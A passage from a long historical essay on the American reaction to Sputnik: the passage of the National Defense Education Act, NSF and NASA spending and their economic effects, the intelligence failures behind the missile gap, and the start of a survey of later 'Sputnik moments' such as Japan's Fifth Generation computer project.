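Stewart McClure, then chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, described the opposition in an oral history, the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). He said the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, fought federal aid with "Reds, race, and religion". Opponents called federal involvement in schools socialist, Southern members feared that federal money would force their schools to integrate, and members disagreed about whether Catholic schools should get any of the money. Hill, who chaired McClure's committee, and Representative Carl Elliott, who chaired the House subcommittee on education, both came from Alabama, where race made the subject especially dangerous.

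Political scientists call what happened next a policy window, a short period in which a crisis makes legislators willing to pass something. People who already have a plan can present it as a response to the crisis, even if they drew it up for other reasons. They have a large advantage, because the window may close before anyone else can write a bill.

McClure saw the opportunity and wrote a memo to Hill. The Senate's history page dates the memo to the day of the launch, but McClure's account suggests November, since he said the staff started work three or four weeks before the middle of December. He was proud to have been first, though he conceded that someone else "probably did a week later". Elliott had reached the same conclusion independently. He was holding hearings on education in South Dakota when he heard about Sputnik, his aide Mary Jolley recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal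 still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. He told his staff to hurry home because "This is our chance to do something."

The argument linking schools to the Soviet threat also predated Sputnik. McClure said he had written memos on Soviet science education to senators in earlier years, probably including Hill in 1955 or 1956, and that the committee had touched on the subject in hearings. Before the launch, that argument had not been enough to get a bill through the House.

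### How the education act passed

McClure and his colleagues asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed, and by mid-December they had a list. Hill's and Elliott's staffs then settled the main points of a bill at a meeting in Montgomery, Alabama. For the hearings, McClure recruited famous scientists, including Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. McClure recalled that if anyone raised the issue of socialism, "we had Edward Teller and the Hydrogen Bomb to clobber them with!"

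McClure also chose the act's title. He thought it "God-awful", since he did not believe the purpose of education was to defend the country, but he asked, "How could you attack it?" A competing bill, the *Educational Development Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958), offered many of the same things without "defense" in its name, including scholarships, better science teaching, graduate fellowships and school counselling. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958), which passed, opens by tying education to national security and "the present emergency".

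The House Committee on Education and Labor's July 1958 report on the bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, put the cost at $840 million over four years, plus $230 million to wind the programmes down. The largest item was $60 million a year for school equipment in science, mathematics and modern languages. Student loans would take $40 million in the first year and new scholarships $17.5 million. Smaller sums would pay for testing and counselling, language centres and fellowships for future college teachers.

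Much of the evidence in the report described problems older than Sputnik. The number of new graduates trained to teach foreign languages had fallen from 2,193 in 1950 to 1,525 in 1957. The share of newly hired college teachers with doctorates had dropped from 31 to 23 per cent in three years. The House committee repeatedly cited a presidential committee on education after high school, which had delivered its second report in July 1957, before Sputnik's launch that October.

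But Sputnik changed the content of federal aid to education as well as its timing. The bill offered no general money for building schools or raising teachers' salaries, which had been the lobbies' two main demands. Its sponsors kept what they could connect to defence: science, mathematics, languages, and finding and supporting able students. They also left the states in charge and included a clause prohibiting federal control of education.

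Three Republicans on the committee, Ralph Gwinn, Clare Hoffman and Donald Nicholson, denied that there was an emergency. They pointed out that engineering enrolment had risen from about 166,000 in 1951 to 297,000 in 1957. They cited a study by Blank and Stigler for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that engineers' pay had been falling relative to other workers' pay since 1890 because supply had grown faster than demand. The head of the National Merit scholarship programme had testified that at least 95 per cent of the 15,000 able students it had identified were already in college. The three argued that schools that taught science badly had chosen to spend their money on courses such as "date behavior" and square dancing.

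Their evidence on pay was strong, because a real shortage of engineers should have pushed salaries up. But it did not rebut the arguments about language teachers or college staff, and a survey of the most able students is weak evidence about the many others whom loans might help. Still, the House committee had shown that parts of American education were weak, but not that this was why the Soviet Union had launched a satellite first.

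The main fight over the National Defense Education Bill was about scholarships. Hill had asked for 40,000, Elliott for 23,000 and Eisenhower for 10,000, according to Time's *Education*. On 5 August 1958, Eisenhower called for "short-term emergency legislation" and fewer scholarships than the House committee had proposed (*Statement by the President on the National Defense Education Bill*, 1958). Opponents in the House attacked scholarships as wasteful and socialist, and the final act gave undergraduates only loans.

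McClure called this a "clever ploy" by Elliott, who had let opponents direct their anger at the scholarships while they ignored the rest of the bill. That may describe the effect better than Elliott's intention. He had walked to university with $2.38 in his pocket and, according to Jolley, went to Congress to create scholarships, so the loans were a real concession for him.

Early in August the House voted 266 to 108 on the rule for debating the bill, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Some accounts treat this as the vote on the act itself. The Senate passed its version 62 to 26 on 13 August. Both houses approved a compromise the following week, the Senate by 66 to 15 and the House by 212 to 85. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September, eleven months after Sputnik.

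Krettek's *A Report from Washington*, written for college librarians, gives the act's estimated cost as $887 million over four years. The act authorised about $183 million for the first year, but this only allowed Congress to provide the money later. Krettek reports that Congress appropriated just $40 million to start it. Krettek also counted more than a thousand education bills in that Congress, which suggests that many other plans were waiting.

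Selling the act as defence led to a loyalty requirement. Near the end of the Senate committee's work, a Republican aide suggested requiring a loyalty oath from professors who took the money. Hill accepted the suggestion, expecting to remove it later, but could not. Everyone who received money under the act had to declare that they did not believe in overthrowing the government. By the time Congress repealed this requirement in 1962, 153 institutions had protested against it.

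Without Sputnik, Congress would probably have passed some kind of education aid eventually, given the number of children and the Senate's repeated votes. It is much less likely that the House would have passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958. The act was the first major federal move into school curricula since 1917, according to Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*.

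### The National Science Foundation's budget

Congress had set up the National Science Foundation in 1950 to pay for basic research and science education. Lehman writes that its budget rose by 271 per cent in one year after Sputnik, "on the way to an increase of 964% in eight years". Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* says that funding tripled right after Sputnik and was a dozen times its earlier level by 1968. The two sets of figures are hard to match exactly, but both show a sudden jump followed by years of growth.

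Lehman's percentages look less dramatic when the two periods are separated. A rise of 271 per cent multiplies a budget by about 3.7, and a rise of 964 per cent multiplies it by about 10.6, so the budget grew to about 2.9 times its size over the remaining seven years, or 16 per cent a year. During the 1960s the number of American college students roughly doubled, from 3.6 million to 7.5 million, and the Moon programme increased the demand for scientists. Congress would have had these reasons to spend more on university research even if Sputnik had been forgotten.

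The foundation had also started small and was already growing quickly. Congress had raised its budget from $16 million to $40 million for the fiscal year that ended in June 1957, before any satellite had flown. The size and speed of the first jump after Sputnik are hard to explain without the alarm, but the 964 per cent does not measure Sputnik's effect.

### Did more Americans become scientists?

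Lehman says the education act paid for the greatest increase in scientific and technical expertise in American history, and for much of the country's national-security talent over the next four decades. He gives no estimate of how many of these people would have studied the same subjects anyway. Engineering enrolment was already rising before the act, and the baby boomers reached college in the 1960s. A convincing test would compare students or colleges that received the money with similar ones that did not.

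Some people credited the act with changing their lives. Shirley Malcom was at a segregated black school in Birmingham, Alabama, when Sputnik went up. She told WHYY that after the act passed, empty laboratories received supplies and "we had real science being taught". She later earned a doctorate in ecology, and doubts that she would have become a scientist without Sputnik and the attention it brought. Her account shows how the equipment money could reach a poor school, but not how often it did.

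Curriculum reform had begun before Sputnik. According to Astronomy, high-school science before the mid-1950s dealt largely with everyday matters such as nutrition and how appliances work, which the education scholar John Rudolph calls "refrigerator physics". Scientists were already asking schools to teach experiments and data analysis, and one group, the Physical Science Study Committee, began rewriting high-school physics in 1956. Its executive director, Elbert Little, said in late 1957 that a teacher and students could build any essential equipment from cheap materials. The three Republicans quoted him to argue against the $60 million a year for equipment.

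The act also affected how schools spent their own money, because the federal government matched what they spent on science equipment but not what they spent on other things. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker in the Senate in 1961 described a school with a beautiful library that had no reference books and a backlog of scientific equipment. He complained that school districts would hire a mathematics teacher when they needed an English teacher. This was a single example from a debate, but matching grants do make the favoured subject cheaper for a district, whatever its pupils need most.

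### What the space race did for the economy

Politicians often justify a new "moonshot" by saying that the original one made the whole economy more productive. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this claim by studying NASA's contracts and American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. Their difficulty was that NASA hired firms that were already good at the technology, and these firms might have grown without the contracts.

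To get round this, Kantor and Whalley used the CIA's estimates of Soviet space technology after 1958 to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technical language. The matches showed which industries in which counties were already working on such technologies before the space race began. Using Soviet technology as the guide kept NASA's preferences out of the measure.

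They then made a triple comparison. In simplified form, let S be the change in output after 1958 in the space industries (transport equipment and electronics), and N the change in other industries. H marks places with above-median space capability before 1958, and L marks the rest. The effect they were looking for is:

(S in H − S in L) − (N in H − N in L)

The first bracket compares the same industries in more and less capable places, which removes anything that affected those industries everywhere. The second removes anything that made the capable places grow faster in general. This leaves the extra growth of space industries in places that were well prepared for the space race. The sample in Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft had 6,759 observations covering 86 urban counties and 19 industries. The places they compared had been on similar paths before 1958, which makes the method more believable.

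In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the favoured firms' growth in employment, output and capital at 35 to 50 per cent. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The firms did not become much more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, even though new technology would have had time to spread by then.

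*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimates that NASA spending had a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning that each dollar produced about 30 cents of extra output, and describes the economic effects as "only modest". Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The 2023 draft had a multiplier of 1.6, about the same as for other government spending. Because the estimate changed so much, it deserves less weight than the finding in both versions that NASA contracts did not noticeably raise productivity in nearby firms and places.

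The study could also miss some benefits. It covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres. It would not detect the benefits of a technology that spread evenly across the country or abroad, because it compares places. Kantor and Whalley acknowledge in the draft that their spillover estimates are probably too low for such reasons. They also list fields that the space race advanced, including integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation.

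Other government research seems to have had much higher returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied major changes in research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War, and estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent on research outside defence. They attribute about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war to government-funded research. Their study measures the whole economy, while Kantor and Whalley's compares places, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Kantor attributes the weak NASA result to the Moon programme having combined and sped up existing ideas, whereas funding basic science produces new ones. If he is right, the money for the National Science Foundation was probably a better economic investment than the money for NASA's contractors.

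### Lasting strength or expensive prestige?

Lehman has the most favourable view of the response. He accepts that it was costly and did not stop Soviet adventures in Berlin and Cuba. But he argues that it eventually transformed the Western democracies and their economies, and that the contrast with Soviet failings hastened the Soviet Union's collapse. He also mentions the argument that the early embarrassments helped by leading to a larger and more successful effort.

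The claim about the Soviet collapse is too broad to test because the two countries differed in so many other ways. The economic part fits poorly with Kantor and Whalley's findings on the most expensive part of the response. Lehman's argument about Polaris is stronger because he can name a weapon, a date and a plausible alternative.

The money for the Moon landing did go on prestige, as critics say, but Kennedy meant it to. Lehman calls Apollo a "counter-Sputnik" that worked, although the Vietnam War overshadowed much of its symbolism. Whalley says that people should judge such a programme by how much they value completing the mission. An American who thought in 1961 that Soviet successes in space were winning over other countries could reasonably have valued it highly, but someone who wanted faster economic growth should have spent the money on something else.

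Congress probably would not have done so. The House had repeatedly refused to fund schools until the spending could be justified as defence, and even then it removed the scholarships. In 1966 alone, NASA spent more than six times what Congress had expected the education act to cost over four years.

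## How did alarm over Sputnik grow into a missile gap that did not exist?

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed in a missile gap, a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that did not exist. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of these missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four. The same agencies had forecast Sputnik fairly well. But they could not see most of the possible launch sites, so they relied on assumptions about what Soviet factories could make and what Soviet leaders wanted.

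### The R-7 as a weapon

Sputnik proved that the R-7 could lift a heavy load, but not that the rocket was a practical weapon or that the Soviet Union was building many of them. The R-7 weighed about 500,000 pounds and used liquid oxygen, which was too cold to leave in the tanks for long. Crews had to fuel the rocket shortly before launch, at a large fixed site that bombers could destroy first. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents on the missile gap, notes that the Soviet Union deployed the R-7 at only one operational location.

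The Soviet missile whose lifting power impressed Americans in October 1957 was large because engineers had designed it early, when nuclear warheads were heavy. In a September 1961 estimate, published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), U.S. intelligence agencies concluded that the missile was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy widely. They thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and go ahead with a smaller missile.

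American analysts had noticed part of the problem by August 1958. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate now published by the State Department, they wrote that an intercontinental missile carrying a 5,000-pound warhead would be hard to move and operate, so the Soviet warhead probably weighed only about 2,000 pounds. The Soviet Union had in fact built an unwieldy missile of this kind, with a warhead of about 6,000 pounds.

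### Where the figure of 500 came from

Before the launches of 1957, US intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961. Afterwards they moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, dated 10 December 1957, forecast 10 prototypes by then. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. The only flights they had as evidence were the two Sputnik launches and two earlier R-7 tests, from which they could learn nothing about mass production.

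In a 1983 book chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers. Air Force intelligence guessed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The figure seemed right because American studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about that many to destroy its targets in the United States.

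A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor then examined the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about double what it should have been. The dispute was still unresolved when Sputnik went up. According to Kaplan, the agencies then dropped the large bomber forecast, and the Air Force "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" while keeping the figure of 500. Analysts could go on believing that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to cripple the United States, but with missiles instead of bombers.

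The December estimate fits Kaplan's account. A footnote states that a substantial capability was "arbitrarily defined" as 500 missiles but does not explain why that number was chosen, so the link to the bombers rests on Kaplan's research.

### What the Soviet Union could build and what it would build

In August 1958 the agencies repeated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They admitted that they had no direct evidence that it was preparing to produce or deploy them. According to another footnote, the numbers measured Soviet capacity and "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

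Politicians and journalists mostly ignored this distinction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, people were comparing unlike things, the missiles that the Soviet Union could build and those that the United States planned to build. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Defence Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union might soon have three missiles for every American one.

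In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, announced that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union probably would do, and that there was no missile gap. The new method was better, but it looked like a trick to make the threat disappear before an election. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January by promising to find out why the administration had changed "the yardstick". CIA director Allen Dulles repeatedly answered that his analysts simply had more evidence.

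The new forecast, which relied on a guess about Soviet intentions instead of Soviet factories, was still far too high. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* explains that the forecast was based partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes, such as attacking American bomber bases.

By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they published three rival projections of the Soviet missile programme, which appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives what each projection implied for mid-1961. The table below also includes the June 1961 forecasts and the true numbers, which the CIA worked out later. Both come from an internal history by the CIA analysts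 Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | none given |
| August 1958 | Agencies jointly | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | none given |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 | 350–450 |
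| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | CIA | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | | **4** | **91** |

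The joint forecast of February 1960 was for 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961, 35 to 50 times the actual number of four. The Army and Navy's figure of 50 was still more than 12 times too high. For mid-1963 the joint forecast was only four or five times the actual number, because by then the Soviet Union was deploying its newer missiles. The agencies were wrong mainly about how fast the build-up would happen. The corrected forecast of September 1961 was about right for 1963.

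### The missing tests and launch sites

Some of the evidence against a large Soviet force was available by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding the true number of Soviet missile tests. Symington took him to see Dulles that August. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Lanphier didn't believe it, because the Soviet Union was forecast to have 100 missiles in service by 1959 or 1960, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He was right that the count and the forecast contradicted each other, but an investigation found no hidden tests, and the mistake was in the forecast.

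Dulles's analysts slowly came to the same view. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected the Soviets to have carried out a total of 30 to 40 tests by the following July, but by August 1959 they had carried out 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash effort. But the panel still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

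The search for launch sites was no more successful. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missile production, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, which would have been very hard to hide. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam.

Analysts disagreed about what the missing evidence meant. The Army's intelligence chief argued in August 1960 that it was itself significant, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Most of the other agencies replied, in effect, that they had not yet looked everywhere. According to Kaplan, officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, where photographs would not show them.

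All the services had a financial interest in the forecasts. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same budget. This made the Army's and Navy's low forecasts easy to dismiss, and the Navy's intelligence office had also damaged its reputation by doubting for years that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Self-interest may explain which forecast each service preferred, but the Army had also supported its forecast with a reason that others could check.

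In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the National Intelligence Estimates, called the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that the agencies had to, because the missile was the one threat that the United States could not answer.

### The Gaither report

A secret report commissioned before Sputnik added to the alarm. On 4 April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. One went to the Security Resources Panel under H. Rowan Gaither, which eventually involved more than ninety people and widened the subject to the whole question of surviving a nuclear war. Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that the country's active defences were "almost insignificant",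 according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). The council received the panel's report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2.

The panel worried most about the American bombers. The United States deterred a Soviet attack by threatening to retaliate, mainly with aircraft that stood at a limited number of unprotected bases. If Soviet missiles could destroy those aircraft on the ground, the threat would lose its force. The panel believed this danger would become critical in 1959 and 1960. According to a record of the council's discussion, available on the website of the advocacy organisation ICAAD, James Killian first asked whether that conclusion was valid, given the likely Soviet threat and American plans.

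This argument did not require the Soviet Union to have more missiles than the United States. About 100 Soviet missiles might have been enough to hit nearly all the bomber bases. Newspapers soon obtained the report's conclusions, and the journalist Chalmers Roberts described them under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made a similar case in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, insisting that the relative number of missiles did not matter.

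But his colleagues' calculations depended on the forecasts. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to outside contractors, so RAND saw mainly the Air Force's figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 250 or 150 Soviet missiles instead of the expected 500. Kaplan notes they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

The bases were vulnerable, and it was sensible to disperse the bombers and keep some of them in the air. The mistake was to expect the danger too soon, since four slow-fuelling Soviet missiles could not have destroyed the American bomber force.

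Eisenhower was less alarmed than his critics partly because he remembered the earlier alarm over a bomber gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to that gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had rested on false assumptions about factories. This made Eisenhower more resistant to the new alarm, though he could not explain all his reasons without revealing the U-2 flights.

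### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet press presented Sputnik as a great victory only after the excited reaction abroad showed the launch's value as propaganda. On 5 October 1957 Pravda printed the mostly technical announcement in a modest front-page column. It gave the satellite a banner headline the next day.

Bird and Bird date misleading Soviet claims about missiles from January 1957, before Sputnik, but Sputnik made the exaggerations believable. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and on 5 February 1959 he announced that the country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". When his son asked why he made such claims, he replied that the number of missiles was not so important: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." The Arms Control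 Association takes this exchange from the son's book.

American analysts had reason to doubt Khrushchev's claim that missiles were being mass-produced, since a rival gains from looking strong. Yet in June 1959 two of the CIA's missile specialists accepted it as fact. In a 1960 estimate, the intelligence agencies conceded that they had not determined a production rate or found an operational launch site. They nevertheless wrote that the test flights "lend credibility to Khrushchev's claim", so a boast meant to impress Americans became part of the evidence for their forecast.

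Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles gained him little. In November 1958 he had given the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, but they held together and he let the deadline pass. Meanwhile, his claims gave the US Air Force and its supporters in Congress an argument for more missiles.

### What Kennedy knew

Senator John F. Kennedy began using the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it part of his 1960 presidential campaign. That October, he said on television that the Soviet Union would lead in "those very decisive weapons of war" for the next few years. He was more careful at other times, and the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as saying, "I want to avoid the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers." A 1960 poll found that 47 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and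 rockets, according to History News Network.

That article also quotes the historian Martin Walker as saying that "there was no missile gap, and Kennedy knew it". The CIA had certainly briefed Kennedy. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes a letter in which Dulles told Eisenhower about briefing him for more than two hours on 23 July 1960. They discussed Soviet missiles, but when Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department.

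The briefing disproves the story that Kennedy was uninformed until he became president. But it does not show that he knew there was no gap, because the CIA did not know it either. The official forecast that July was still 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, and the CIA's own figure a week later was 150. Day accepts that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. Kennedy probably knew that the experts disagreed, and he spoke with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

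### How the count was settled

To disprove the missile gap, the CIA had to show that missiles were absent across the whole Soviet Union, but U-2 aircraft could photograph only strips of it. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose main targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and flights over the Soviet Union ended. According to Parkinson and Potter, photographs from that flight would have shown launch facilities at both sites.

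Corona, a secret satellite that returned its film to Earth in a capsule, worked for the first time that August after a long series of failures. Its first successful mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but ICBM sites were large, and analysts knew where to look because the sites had to be near railways. A mission in December photographed a missile site for the first time, at Plesetsk. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and many of the suspected sites were empty.

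Other evidence explained why there were so few R-7s. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to Tyuratam, after which testing stopped for three months. They gradually learned that a missile had exploded on its pad, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The missile was a new type whose fuel could stay in its tanks, and the Soviet Union was already replacing the R-7 with it.

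Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was spying for the CIA and the British. In a report of 16 May 1961, his American handlers recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His account was not conclusive on its own, but it agreed with the photographs. Inlow thought that, after three years of urgent collection, the evidence for a large force "really hadn't been much".

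The agencies still lowered their estimates cautiously. In June 1961 the CIA's estimate was 50 to 100 missiles, but the CIA soon told the White House that this was probably too high, according to a memo published by the State Department. On 21 September the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported the reduction in the *Washington Post*. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows the agencies concluding in 1963 that the R-7 had never occupied more than four operational launchers at one complex.

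### How far the estimates were to blame

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the forecasts, wrote a review for the CIA's director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. In this paper, part of the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), he concluded that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the crisis partly on Soviet missile tests and satellites, which had impressed everyone, including the analysts. He also blamed politicians for publicly comparing forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans, since the agencies had neither made that comparison nor published their figures.

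Stoertz acknowledged that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force and had treated missing evidence as uninformative. But his conclusion is kind to his employer. Anyone claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead needed a number for its missiles, and the most authoritative one came from the estimates. The leaks, the boasts and the election made that number politically powerful. Without it, critics would have had only Sputnik and a general fear of falling behind, roughly as they did in October 1957.

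### The American build-up and the missiles in Cuba

Before US intelligence agencies corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles in September 1961, the United States had begun or accelerated about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes, including Polaris. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) argues that Kennedy's administration kept the myth of a gap alive to justify a build-up. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two extra appropriations that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent.

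The mistaken count cannot explain all of this. In February 1961, months before the formal estimates fell, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that he had found no gap. Much of the money Kennedy requested that July, during a new crisis over Berlin, was for conventional forces. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* notes that many Americans wanted stronger policies against communism outside Europe. On 20 July, according to The American Prospect (1994), officials briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have clear missile superiority by late 1963.

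The timing of Minuteman, a missile that crews could keep ready in underground silos, also does not fit the simple story well. The Air Force deployed its first Minutemen in 1962, when the government knew the true Soviet count, and eventually had 1,000. According to Gresham, Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. Officials could point out that the Soviet Union was likely to build hundreds of missiles later, as it did. But Kennedy had also promised a stronger defence, and the programme's powerful supporters still wanted it after the gap disappeared.

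Speeding up programmes before September 1961 therefore looks at least partly like an overreaction, because officials justified it by citing Soviet missiles that did not exist. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said privately of the years before satellite photography, "We were building things we didn't need to build." Kennedy's government had much better information when it chose to expand the force after September 1961.

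The connection with Cuba is looser. In 1961 the agencies believed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Such missiles could hit American cities from Cuba, so moving some there in 1962 was a quick way for Khrushchev to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. His need to do so became more urgent after the United States publicly exposed his bluff, and the American build-up made the shortage look worse.

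But Khrushchev had other motives. He said he wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had helped exiles to invade in April 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, just across the Black Sea. NATO had agreed in December 1957 to accept such missiles in Europe, so this grievance stemmed more directly from Sputnik than from the mistaken missile count. The participants' own accounts need to be treated with caution. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* calls Khrushchev's memoirs self-serving, and Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, makes a similar complaint about the memoirs of Kennedy's advisers.

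If the intelligence agencies had counted Soviet missiles correctly from the start, Khrushchev would still have had few ICBMs in 1962, plenty of medium-range missiles and an ally 90 miles from Florida. He might have faced a smaller American force and felt less need to catch up, but nobody can know whether that would have kept the missiles out of Cuba.

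## What followed from later events that were called Sputnik moments?

Between 1957 and 2025 people compared at least four other events with Sputnik. Japan's plan for a new kind of computer, announced in 1981, led to large research programmes in the United States and Europe, although Japan had not yet built anything. In 2010 a Chinese supercomputer became the fastest in the world, which led to a presidential speech but little other action. A Go-playing program's victories in 2016 and 2017 probably strengthened Chinese plans for AI already under way. China's test of an orbital weapon in 2021 mostly gave American officials another reason to continue what they were doing.

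### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented foreign delegations in Tokyo with a ten-year plan to build a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations were built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors, respectively. The fifth would use many processors at once and would reason. Its programs would consist of statements treated as true, and it would answer a question by proving a further statement from them. The planners wanted it to make between 100 million and a billion such inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

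Japan had demonstrated none of this when the project began in 1982. People believed in it because Japanese companies had succeeded in other industries, and had overtaken the Americans in memory chips within a decade. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, warned the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that computers would be next: "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry." That year the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Sputnik had been direct evidence about Soviet rockets, but success with cars and memory chips was much weaker evidence of whether anyone could build a reasoning machine.

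### How DARPA used the Japanese plan

The main American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*, a book that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished.

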